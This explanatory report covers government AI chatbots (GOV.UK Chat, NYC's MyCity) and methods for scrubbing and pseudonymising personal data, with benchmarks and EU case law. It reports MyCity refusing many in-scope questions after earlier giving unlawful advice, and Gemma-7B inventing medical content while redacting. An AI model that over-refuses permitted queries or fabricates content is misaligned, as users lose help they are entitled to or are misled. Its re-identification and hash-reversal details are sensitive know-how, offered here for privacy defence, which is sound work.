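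The Government Digital Service reports that pilot users found the average wait of 10.7 seconds acceptable but were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. Users also liked streaming, but the output check, like many harm filters, needs a finished draft. Completeness is especially hard to judge from a partial answer because an essential condition may still be coming. The team expects the redesign needed for streaming to take substantial work.

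The tool became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched on 14 May. By then, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance had stayed at the level of the recent pilot. Staff review flagged conversations only after users have seen the answers, so if 10,000 of the questions received an answer and 90% of those answers were accurate, users saw about 1,000 that did not meet the accuracy standard.

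LITRG found accuracy below 90% in its own tests, though it asked only a few questions, all about tax. The chatbot answered a question about bank interest well, but it said that someone giving a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a lot of tax.

### MyCity, from launch to removal

New York City released the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it the following year. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes some of the results. Besides the answer about tips, the chatbot suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who used federal housing vouchers and that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

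The errors continued after they were first reported. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, describes an answer in which the chatbot wrongly stated that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. In another, it stated that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, and that staff should assess the damage and inform customers.

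Eric Adams, then the mayor, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that developers improve new technology by letting users find its problems. The city corrected some answers, strengthened the disclaimer and appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025, the city extended the tool from business rules to general city services.

The New York City Comptroller, in an *Audit Report* on the MyCity project (December 2025), found that the chatbot now often declined to answer when it should have answered. City staff had examined 48 questions within its scope and found that it had not answered 23 of them. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. Changing the word order, or typing "nyc" instead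 of "NYC", could also change the result.

City officials maintained that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures as a share of all questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7%. That range includes GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but this does not mean the two tools were equally good. The British assessors required an answer to meet every standard of published guidance. The New York figures came from weekly reports whose reliability the auditors doubted, partly because the August report recorded no inconsistent answers.

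User feedback is inconclusive. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 gave it a thumbs down. The auditors stressed that this was 71% of ratings, while the city preferred to count negative ratings as a share of all responses, about 2%. Unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, so 71% is probably too high for users as a whole. The city's figure understates dissatisfaction because it counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

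The British government's and New York City's projects differ most clearly in their testing. The British team published the results of two large pilots before opening its tool to every app user. When the comptroller asked about New York's testing, the city supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

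### What a disclaimer achieves

The MyCity chatbot had a disclaimer while it was giving unlawful advice, and neither the disclaimer nor later changes to it made the answers more accurate. The early version warned that the chatbot might sometimes produce incorrect, harmful or biased information. Later versions told people not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice, and eventually users had to accept its limitations before they could ask anything.

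A disclaimer can still help someone who doesn't know that chatbots make mistakes, especially if it comes with a way to check. According to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), new users of GOV.UK Chat see three introductory screens, one of which warns of errors and encourages them to check the sources. A careful user can then follow the source links to the winter fuel guidance and find that the limit applies to total income.

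The same warning appears on good and bad answers alike, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. At 90% accuracy, someone who reads the sources will usually find nothing wrong and may stop checking. Checking also takes up the time that the chatbot was supposed to save. Participants in the pilots appreciated the source links, but that doesn't show how often people follow them when they have a real question and are in a hurry.

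Other features of a government chatbot encourage people to trust it. Jevin West, a University of Washington researcher, told Offenhartz that people give government a different level of trust. The Public Sector Network essay adds that people can reasonably assume from a clear, personal answer that the tool has already interpreted the rules. That impression works against a general warning on every screen.

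A disclaimer also shifts responsibility towards the user. GOV.UK Chat's terms make users responsible for checking its answers, and Which? thinks the repeated warnings make it unlikely that a taxpayer could overturn a penalty by blaming the chatbot. The warnings may therefore protect the government without helping a taxpayer who is penalised after acting on a wrong answer.

A warning is more useful when it is specific to the answer. The pensioner needed to know that income from savings or a part-time job might put them over the limit, more than they needed to know that AI can make mistakes. The tool could have put that condition in the first sentence.

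## Scrubbing personal data from outputs

A groundedness check will pass someone's private phone number if the number is in a source. To catch it, a tool needs a scrubbing program, or scrubber.

Whether to remove a personal detail from an answer depends partly on how it got there. If a user types in her own address and the chatbot repeats it, nobody else learns it unless the organisation shares the exchange. Some answers, such as a letter about her claim, need her name and address. A detail from a retrieved document is riskier because it may belong to someone else.

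Personal details from the model's training data are the hardest to anticipate. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 reproduced phone numbers and email addresses from their training text when researchers tried to extract them. An organisation that uses another company's model can't clean the training data, so it has to catch these details in the output.

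### One paragraph through a scrubber

Suppose a tool is preparing a public report on a consultation about water supply, and it drafts this invented summary of one response:

> Margaret Okafor, 58, has taught the harp at the primary school in Little Wenlow since her husband died in the 2019 flood. She has Addison's disease and needs a reliable supply. She complained to Jordan at the water company, who never rang back. Her number is 07700 900461, her work extension is 4417 and her email is m.okafor@example.com. Her sister's number is oh double seven double oh, nine hundred, one two three.

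The scrubber starts with pattern rules, which describe the format of a detail. A British mobile number, for example, has eleven digits and starts with 07. The rules find Okafor's mobile number and email address almost instantly. They miss her sister's number, which contains no digits, and probably miss the extension, because 4417 could be a price or a reference. A rule that removed every four-digit number would catch the extension but also delete the year of the flood.

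The next step is name recognition, in which a model trained on labelled examples marks the people, places and organisations in the text. It would probably find "Margaret Okafor" and "Little Wenlow". "Jordan" is harder because, as Garza and colleagues point out, it can be a person or a country. "Addison" is a surname, but here it is part of the name of an illness. Myntti (2025), in *Zero-Shot Approach to Redacting Personally Identifiable Information in Medical Reports*, warns that scrubbers may remove diseases named after people. If this scrubber did, the report would lose the reason Okafor needs a reliable supply.

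A language model can then use the surrounding words to settle doubtful cases. OpenAI released a small model for this purpose, Privacy Filter, in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It can run on a laptop, so an organisation doesn't have to send unscrubbed text to another company. The model uses the words on both sides of each token to assign it to one of eight categories, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, or to none. A final step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which helps the filter mask a complete phone number instead of fragments.

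de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured how much the model depends on clues. When words such as "this is my home landline number" came just before a phone number, it caught 92% of the numbers. It caught 57% when the clue came afterwards and 32% when there was no clue. In another test, with digits spelled out as words, it caught 67% of the personal details. It would therefore have a good chance of catching the work extension, and a fair chance of catching the sister's number.

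These results matter for chatbots, whose answers can be very short. If someone asks for Margaret Okafor's phone number and the draft answer contains only digits, the words that identify them as a phone number are in the question, so a scrubber that examines only the answer may miss them. Streaming could cause a similar problem, because the tool may show a number before the model has written the words that explain it.

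Finally, the scrubber deletes or masks what it has found. Deletion leaves gaps that can make a text hard to follow, so many scrubbers insert a label instead. Others use consistent stand-ins, so that readers can follow the same person through a text. If every step worked as intended, the masked summary would read:

> [NAME], 58, has taught the harp at the primary school in [PLACE] since her husband died in the 2019 flood. She has Addison's disease and needs a reliable supply. She complained to [NAME] at the water company, who never rang back. Her number is [PHONE], her work extension is [PHONE] and her email is [EMAIL]. Her sister's number is [PHONE].

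Privacy Filter has no category for a job, an illness or a bereavement, so it can leave in details that would identify a person to anyone from their village. A general language model could remove these details, but only if its instructions made clear that they count as personal data.

### How misses add up

A scrubber with 99% recall misses one identifier in a hundred, and a single miss can expose someone. If each text contains ten identifiers and the misses are independent, the scrubber catches all ten in 90.4% of texts (0.99^10) and leaves at least one in the other 9.6%.

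| Recall per identifier | Texts with 10 identifiers that keep at least one | Texts with 50 identifiers that keep at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

In practice, misses tend to cluster. A scrubber that fails to recognise one spelled-out phone number will probably miss the next one too. If misses clustered completely, a scrubber with 99% recall could miss all ten identifiers in 1% of texts and none in the rest. If no text had more than one miss, 10% of texts would still contain an identifier. The figure of 9.6% is therefore close to the highest possible share of texts affected, though clustered misses reveal more about each affected person.

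Many scrubbers don't reach 99%. Privacy Filter had a recall of 98% on its developers' main benchmark. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested it independently on 32 sets of texts in 14 languages, and its recall was between 70% and 85% on most of the sets designed for personal data. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because Uppala counted a detail only if the filter marked exactly where it began and ended, while the developers counted token by token. Even so, an organisation that relied on the 98% figure could badly underestimate how much its scrubber would miss.

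### When a scrubbed text still identifies someone

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a reader could still work out who a scrubbed text is about, which counting missed identifiers doesn't show.

The texts were based on US census records of people who were almost unique on five indirect identifiers, such as date of birth, occupation and state of residence. Each person also had invented direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, and the profile for each text included one of these. GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. It stated the details plainly in some texts and in unusual ways in others. In a third group, it only implied the indirect identifiers and did not have to include a direct one.

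The researchers scrubbed the texts with 12 tools and asked GPT-4.1 to guess the missing details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if its correct guesses narrowed the possibilities to fewer than five people in the United States.

| Scrubber | Plainly written details | Oddly written details | Implied details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
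| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure here refers to Microsoft's commercial service for detecting personal data. Presidio, also from Microsoft, is free software that combines pattern rules with name recognition. GPT-4.1 received a short prompt, written by Anthropic, to replace all personally identifying information with "XXX".

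When the details were plainly written, the tools usually removed the direct identifiers, and most re-identifications came from combinations of indirect ones. Many tools also missed direct identifiers when the details were written in unusual ways. Azure missed a name spelled out letter by letter, and GPT-4.1 missed a phone number written in words. Tools could be inconsistent even within one text. GLiNER, a name-recognition tool, masked "John Barker" when he introduced himself but left his name in the chatbot's reply.

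These percentages don't apply to ordinary texts about ordinary people, because the researchers deliberately chose people who were easy to single out. On the other hand, a model newer than GPT-4.1 might recover more. The definition of success was also fairly lenient. A text could pass if its details fitted five people, which would give those five little protection if it described a serious illness.

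Krčo and colleagues also tested an iterative method, in which one model tries to guess personal details from a text, another rewrites the text to prevent those guesses, and the process repeats. When they gave it the benchmark's exact list of 15 kinds of identifier, re-identification fell to 2% for plainly written details and 18% for oddly written ones. With Presidio's standard list, the rates were 56% and 84%, higher than Presidio's own rates.

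The iterative method is therefore promising when an organisation knows what to look for. A benefits office could list the details that usually appear in its letters. A general chatbot's operator would find this much harder, because a mention of a harp or a flood might identify someone, and neither is likely to be on a standard list.

The experiment also shows why recall alone is misleading: it gives every identifier equal weight, but some reveal much more than others. A scrubber that removed everything from the Okafor summary except her email address would have high recall and still expose her. One that left only her age and the word "she" would miss more details but protect her much better.

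An overall recall figure can also hide failures on the most sensitive information. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented documents in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of low-sensitivity details, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the most sensitive details, which include religion, health and criminal offences. GPT-4.1 found 74% of those and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. The researchers caution that invented documents may state a religion or an illness more clearly than real ones do, so the language models could do worse on real documents.

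### Other languages and local formats

Most of the RAT-Bench texts were in English. When Krčo and colleagues tested 50 texts in each of the other languages, with the personal details written plainly, Presidio gave almost no protection.

| Scrubber | English | Spanish | Simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Presidio | 48% | 88% | 86% |

The researchers had switched Presidio to a name-recognition model for each language, but they think these models are weaker than the English one. GPT-4.1 needed only an added instruction about the language. Vats and colleagues likewise found that the two large language models did best in all 25 languages they tested.

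Using a language model alone does not solve the problem. Myntti tried a method that uses a model's predictions to find the most informative words in a text, on the theory that these often identify someone. The method could not reliably find personal data in medical records in English, Finnish or Spanish. Finnish words also change form according to their role in a sentence, so methods designed for English often need adapting.

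Results for Privacy Filter vary greatly with the test. In the developers' tests on invented texts, it caught 86% of personal details in Arabic and 89% in Russian. Uppala found that it almost completely failed on names in Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, scoring 0.04 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. But Uppala's test used general texts such as news, and the filter scored only 0.40 on the English ones. Some of the names may also have belonged to public figures, whom the developers trained the filter to leave alone. An organisation would need to test the filter on its own texts in each language to know which result is closer to what it would get.

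People with uncommon names may get less protection even when they write in English. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that their filter may miss names that are rare in its training data or follow different conventions. A public service with users from many countries should therefore check recall separately for different kinds of names, because a good average could hide poor protection for a minority.

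Local formats cause similar failures. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested scrubbers on 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals. One tool, AnonCAT, caught only 24% of phone numbers at first, largely because it did not recognise the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. After the researchers adapted it with 365 local examples, it caught 99%. However, its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%, possibly because the new training displaced some of its earlier learning. An organisation that retrains a scrubber to fix one weakness needs to retest it on every type of personal data.

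### The cost of removing too much

A scrubber could remove every personal detail by deleting the whole text. Some come surprisingly close.

Only 3.65% of the words in the hospital records were identifying. Kuo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a small language model, caught 99% of these words, but its precision was 7.7%, meaning that about 12 of every 13 words it removed were harmless. At those rates, a scrubber would delete nearly half of all the words in the records. The deletions included symptoms and diagnoses, which medical researchers often need.

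Azure balanced recall and precision much better, at 95.0% and 92.8% respectively. A single clinician working by hand achieved 98.6% and 96.7%. These results are weak evidence of performance on patients' names, because 99.6% of the names in the records belonged to staff.

Examples can help a language model remove less text that isn't personal data. When Kuo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten examples of correctly scrubbed records, its precision rose considerably and its recall changed little. Some smaller models had the more serious problem of inventing content. Gemma-7B made up medical history and treatment advice when it was supposed to be removing names, so a scrubber like this could introduce false statements into an answer that had already passed a groundedness check.

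One way to prevent such additions is to have the model list the details to remove and let an ordinary program remove them. That program can also remove too much if it isn't written carefully. In a text that Krčo and colleagues scrubbed with Azure, "know" became "k\*\*\*" and "honestly" became "h\*\*\*stly", apparently because the program had removed "now" and "one" wherever those letters occurred. Azure's re-identification rates in RAT-Bench were low partly because it removed text aggressively, including harmless words such as "patient".

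A scrubber may also delete a helpline number, an office address or a deadline from public advice because it looks like personal data. In an example email OpenAI uses to illustrate Privacy Filter, the filter masks a product's planned launch date, although the date isn't information about a private person. An organisation can reduce such errors by giving the scrubber a list of its own public contact details to leave alone. Dates are harder, because the same date could be a filing deadline in one answer and someone's birthday in another.

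Making a detail more general can protect a person without leaving a gap in the text. In the Okafor summary, a scrubber could change "taught the harp at the primary school in Little Wenlow" to "works in education". Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, tested this approach on text that users were about to send to an outside AI model. Some of the texts contained trade secrets that a reader could work out from context. Their method made 90% of these safe by the study's standard, compared with less than 5% for pattern rules and name recognition. It worked poorly when the user needed an exact detail, such as an error code from a company's own software, because a vaguer description made the question useless.

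Summarizing a text can reduce the risk of re-identification further. Krčo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to describe each text in no more than two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. In a test on 50 texts, the re-identification rate was 4% for both plainly and oddly written details, and 1% for implied ones. Such a summary would be enough for a report on what people generally think about their water supply, but it wouldn't help a reader who wanted Okafor's account in her own words.

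### Keeping personal data out of the sources

If a phone number never enters the tool's sources, the search can't retrieve it. GOV.UK Chat excludes whole documents that are likely to contain personal data, so it doesn't depend on finding every name in them. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest using their filter to clean text before an organisation stores it or makes it searchable.

Cleaning the source documents has practical advantages over scrubbing each answer. The organisation can do it once per document, with no user waiting, so it can use a slower model and have staff check the results. A complete document also gives the scrubber more clues than a short answer. A number under the heading "Home telephone" is much easier to recognise than the same number on its own.

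An organisation may also know many of the identifiers in advance. If it has a client database, a program can search the sources for clients' exact names and reference numbers. Kuo and colleagues describe how the creators of MIMIC, a large public collection of medical records, combined this approach with pattern rules. Recall on test records was 94.3%, so the combined method still missed some identifiers. A list of known identifiers could miss misspellings, nicknames and the names of relatives who are not in the database.

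Removing personal data from an assistant's sources doesn't help with details that the user types in or that the model memorised in training. An assistant that drafts letters about benefit claims also needs details of who is claiming and why. Its output scrubber should let through the recipient's details but block anyone else's, which a general-purpose scrubber can't do without information about the case.

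Using both safeguards can greatly reduce the risk. If each catches 99% of identifiers and their misses are independent, only one source identifier in 10,000 could get past both. Running the same scrubber twice would help much less, because it would tend to miss the same details each time. A better combination might use pattern rules and a list of known names on the sources, then a language model on the output.

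The water consultation would have to give the tool its responses, because the report is based on them, but it could collect names and contact details in separate fields and withhold those. The output scrubber would then have to deal only with what people wrote in their comments, including the harp, the flood and the sister's phone number.

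## Replacing identities with pseudonyms

Suppose the water company that Margaret Okafor complained to uses an AI tool to report on its complaints, and one invented case note reads:

> Margaret Okafor complained to Jordan Pell in March, and Pell never rang back. In May, Okafor complained again.

Pseudonymisation replaces each name with a stand-in. The table shows the note with the names blacked out and then with three kinds of stand-in.

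| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Black bars | ████ complained to ████ in March, and ████ never rang back. In May, ████ complained again. |
| Numbered tokens | Person 1 complained to Person 2 in March, and Person 2 never rang back. In May, Person 1 complained again. |
| Keyed hash | Person 7f3a9c complained to Person b20e51 in March, and b20e51 never rang back. In May, 7f3a9c complained again. |
| Invented names | Helen Marsh complained to Daniel Reeve in March, and Reeve never rang back. In May, Marsh complained again. |

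A reader can't tell from black bars whether one customer complained twice or two customers complained once each. Any of the stand-ins makes it clear that an employee ignored a customer, who then had to complain again.

AI models also need to follow who did what, and Grötzner and Tippe argue that models handle a text less well when redaction breaks it into fragments. Replacement still has to be careful, because in one test they cite, letting a model freely rewrite users' requests harmed the later answers more than removing words did.

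### Numbered tokens

The tool gives each person a number and records the matches in a table, such as Person 1 for Margaret Okafor and Person 2 for Jordan Pell. Anyone with the table can reverse the replacement. Even without the table, the numbers can reveal information about the names if the tool assigns them in alphabetical order, so random codes are safer.

In 2018, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, used random codes when it invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), people first registered with proof of identity, and each comment they later submitted through an online form received a random 33-digit code. The staff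 who read the comments had no access to the registration data or to the key that linked it to the codes. The SRB kept the key so that it could prove, in court if necessary, that it had considered every comment.

Destroying the table doesn't always make the replacement irreversible. If an organisation publishes quotations under tokens and keeps the original responses, its staff can search the originals for a quoted sentence and find out who wrote it.

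Okafor will be Person 1 in every document only if the tool uses the same table throughout. If it starts a new table for each document, Person 1 will be somebody else in the next one.

### Keyed hashes

A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and there is no practical way to run the formula backwards. A tool can therefore turn Okafor's customer number into a code without storing a table.

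But nobody needs to run the formula backwards if there are few possible inputs. If the customer number has nine digits, for example, there are only a billion possibilities. Someone who knows which hash function the tool used can calculate the code for each of them and look for the one in the report. At ten million attempts a second, this takes 100 seconds, and the resulting list reveals every other customer's number too. The same attack works on phone numbers and dates of birth. It also works on most names, because lists of names are easy to find.

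A keyed hash adds a secret key, a long random number that the tool mixes into the calculation. An outsider can still list all the customer numbers but can't calculate their codes without the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess by trial and error.

Whoever holds the key can still try all billion customer numbers in 100 seconds. The key therefore needs as much protection as a token table, and it is much easier to copy. If the key leaks, it exposes every document that used it. The organisation can change the key for new documents, but this does not protect those already published.

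With the same key, Okafor gets the same code in every document, even if different offices produce the documents years apart. An organisation can prevent this by using a different key for each project. The input must also match exactly, so "Margaret Okafor" and "M. Okafor" produce unrelated codes. This makes a customer number a better input than a name.

### Invented names

Realistic names are the easiest stand-ins to read. They also help hide any real name that a scrubber misses, which would be obvious among numbered tokens but is hard to pick out among invented names. However, staff checking the text will also find the missed name hard to spot.

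Whether anyone can recover the real names depends on what the tool keeps. If it stores a list of replacements, anyone with the list can find out that Helen Marsh is Okafor. If it chooses pseudonyms at random and discards the list, nobody can, but Okafor will get a different pseudonym in the next document. A tool can also use a keyed hash of the real name to choose a pseudonym from a fixed set. This keeps her pseudonym the same without storing the replacements, though two people will sometimes get the same one unless the tool checks for it.

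An invented name can carry information about the real one. If a tool replaces a Nigerian surname with another Nigerian surname, it preserves a clue to the person's background. Giving everyone an English surname removes that clue but may mislead readers about who complained. Readers should at least know that the names are invented.

Numbers sometimes need realistic replacements too. Grötzner and Tippe describe a system that encrypts a social security number as another number in the same format, so it still fits wherever the original did. The system adds random noise to salaries instead, because their size matters.

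### What a consistent stand-in reveals

If a person keeps the same pseudonym across records, a reader can link everything the records say about them. One complaint about "Person 1" might mention a school, another an illness and a third a bereavement. Each detail could describe many people, but all three together may describe only one.

A person can be identifiable even when nobody involved knows their name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Several websites send an advertising company details of the pages people visit, with a pseudonym derived from each visitor's device. The company never receives a name, but it can follow each person from site to site and choose which adverts to show them. The EDPB considers this enough to identify them, because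 the company can distinguish each person from the rest and treat them differently.

The SRB avoided this kind of link by giving every comment its own code. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants, but someone who saw only the codes couldn't tell which comments had the same author.

How consistent pseudonyms need to be depends on their purpose. To count repeat complaints, the water company needs one pseudonym per customer across all its records. To publish a few quotations, it probably doesn't need pseudonyms at all. The EDPB's earlier draft on pseudonymisation also bases the choice between replacing and deleting an identifier on the purpose, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025).

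### How AI tools mix people up

When a person's details come from a database, a customer number shows which records belong together, but an AI tool working on ordinary text has to infer whether two names refer to the same person.

The tool may give two people the same pseudonym. If two employees are called Jordan, it could make both of them Person 2, and one will appear to have ignored customers who were actually the other's. This can also happen when a tool splits a long document into parts, numbers the people in each part separately, and then joins the parts. Several people will then be Person 1.

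Shortened hashes can also give two people the same pseudonym. A common type of hash has 64 characters, which is too long for a readable report, so the example above uses six. There are about 16.8 million possible six-character codes. Among 5,000 customers, the chance that at least two share a code is about 52%. With 12 characters, the chance is less than one in 20 million.

The opposite mistake is to split one person into several. "Margaret Okafor", "Mrs Okafor" and "Maggie" might become three people, and a customer who complained three times would look like three customers who each complained once. When it's unclear whether two names refer to the same person, splitting is usually the safer mistake. It makes the count wrong, but it doesn't blame anyone for something another person did. The organisation could have staff settle the doubtful cases before it publishes any totals.

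An invented name can belong to a real person. If the water company employs a Daniel Reeve, readers may believe he ignored a customer. The tool can check its invented names against lists of staff and customers, but it can't check them against everyone in the country. Numbered tokens don't have this problem, so they are a better choice when the text accuses someone.

Some organisations replace names with pseudonyms before they send a text to an outside AI company, because the company may keep a copy. Grötzner and Tippe point out that the company's normal retention period is no guarantee, since litigation has forced OpenAI to keep logs it would usually delete. The outside model writes its draft with the pseudonyms, and a program at the organisation then restores the real names. Mistakes can also happen at this last step.

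Suppose the water company uses one draft for both a letter to Okafor and a public report. If the program restores the names as soon as the draft comes back, the names will appear in the report too. A scrubber that checked the draft before this step would have found nothing wrong. It is safer to store the draft with its stand-ins and restore names only at the end, once it is clear who will read the text. The program should then have access only to the names that this reader may see. Okafor's letter needs her own name and perhaps Pell's, but not those of other customers.

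Restoring the real names can also go wrong. A simple find-and-replace program that changes "Person 1" back to "Margaret Okafor" will also change "Person 12" to "Margaret Okafor2". If the model has changed "Person 1" to "the first customer", the program won't find anything to restore.

### When pseudonymised data is still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, including most pseudonymised data, but not to anonymous data.

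Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information. The organisation must keep that information separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures. Replacing "Okafor" with "Person 1" therefore isn't enough if the table linking the two is in the same shared folder as the edited text.

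Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's introductory text, deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering all the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. Pseudonymised data counts as information about an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to attribute it to them.

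It was unclear whether pseudonymised data remained personal data if anyone, anywhere, could link it back to a person. The EDPB's January 2025 draft guidelines took the broad view that data remained personal if it could be attributed to a person with additional information, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). In September 2025, the EU's highest court gave a more qualified answer in the SRB case.

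The SRB had sent 1,104 of the coded comments to Deloitte, the firm that had carried out a valuation for it. Only a limited number of Deloitte's staff could open the files, and Deloitte never had access to the registration data. Some participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed with them. The SRB argued that it had not shared personal data, because Deloitte could not tell who had written the comments.

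The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could connect them to their authors. They could be non-personal for Deloitte only if it could not undo the safeguards or identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

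It didn't need to, because the complaint was about what the SRB had told people. When an organisation collects data from people, it must tell them who may receive it. The SRB could identify the participants at that point, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to consider a separate argument about good administration. *EDPS v SRB* concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data and pseudonymisation as the GDPR does, according to *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* by the law firm Baker Botts.

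On this reasoning, an organisation that plans to send pseudonymised responses to an outside AI company should tell people so when it collects the responses. The responses will often be personal data for the AI company too. Under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, a company that processes data on a client's behalf has to treat the data as personal if the client can identify the people in it. For an independent research institute that receives coded hospital records and decides for itself how to use them, the test is whether the institute itself can identify the people in the records.

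The EDPB, which supported the EDPS in court, had warned that this approach might let organisations share or publish pseudonymised data without restriction. The judges replied that whether the data is personal must be assessed again each time it is passed on. If Deloitte passed the comments to someone who might reasonably be able to identify their authors, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for anything the recipient did with them.

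IQVIA, a health data company, tried to rely on the judgment in France. It had one database of records from about 14,000 pharmacies and another of records from several thousand doctors. *Health data* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection regulator CNIL, explains why CNIL's sanctions committee rejected the company's argument that the data was anonymous. Each patient had a unique identifier, which made it possible to follow their care over time. The records included year of birth, gender and prescriptions, and the doctors' records added details such as diagnoses, number of children and sick leave. The committee found that someone could identify patients by combining this information with public data.

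IQVIA's role also differed from Deloitte's. CNIL treated everything from collection in the pharmacies to the final upload as one process with a single objective, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French data protection authority* (2026). Trusted third parties had applied the pseudonyms, but this did not make IQVIA a mere recipient. CNIL fined the company €5 million in May 2026 for failures that included poor security and not properly informing patients. Data protection rules applied because the pseudonymised data was not anonymous, though using pseudonyms was not itself the offence.

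These rules may still change. The EDPB was still working on its pseudonymisation guidelines in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. It took comments on the anonymisation draft until 30 October. EU governments have also agreed a negotiating position on a wider reform of digital law, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation.

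### Why publication is the hardest case

Deloitte's access to the comments was restricted to a secure server and a short list of authorised staff, and there was a database that it couldn't open. But an organisation that publishes a text can't control who reads it or what else those readers know.

In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice considered an EU body's press release that described a person without naming them. The court asked whether readers could reasonably identify the person by combining the description with information on the internet. The press release was meant for journalists, so the EDPB concludes that the assessment had to cover investigative journalists, who have better research skills than most people.

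Some readers can identify a person behind a pseudonym without research skills because they already know the person. In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute that holds a table of medical data under strong security can reasonably ignore the patients' friends and relatives, since they are extremely unlikely to see the table. A publisher has to consider such readers because they could see what it publishes.

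The EDPB proposes three tests, and data that passes all of them can count as anonymous. No combination of details should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to link the data to other records about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual from it. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to look more closely.

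Suppose the water consultation publishes Okafor's response under the name "Person 1". Only one person teaches the harp at the primary school in Little Wenlow, so if the school's website lists its music teachers, anyone can link the response to her name and infer that she has Addison's disease. They can do this without the water company's token table, so keeping the table safe doesn't prevent it.

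Contractual promises not to identify people don't help much either. The law treats a means of identification as unlikely to be used if it is illegal and the ban works in practice. The EDPB does not give a contract the same weight, because the parties may change it or ignore it. A publisher also usually has no contract with its readers.

A report can also become easier to trace after publication, as new information appears and search tools improve. An organisation that keeps its data private can reassess the risk and restrict access, but a publisher can't recall downloaded copies. If even one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the organisation handles that person's record separately.

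Organisations can still publish pseudonymised texts, but the GDPR applies, so they need a legal basis for publishing and must meet their other duties to the people concerned. The EDPB tells organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, so a consultation that replaces names with tokens shouldn't promise anonymity on that basis alone.

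## Identifying people after names have been removed

Suppose a city of 500,000 people publishes a report on flooding that mentions an unnamed 58-year-old midwife whose car was swept away. Each detail rules out most of the people who matched the previous ones.

| Detail | Share of people it fits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | | 500,000 |
| Works as a midwife | 0.06% of residents | 300 |
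| Is 58 | 2% of midwives | 6 |
| Lost a car in a flood | 1 in 500 | Almost certainly 1 |

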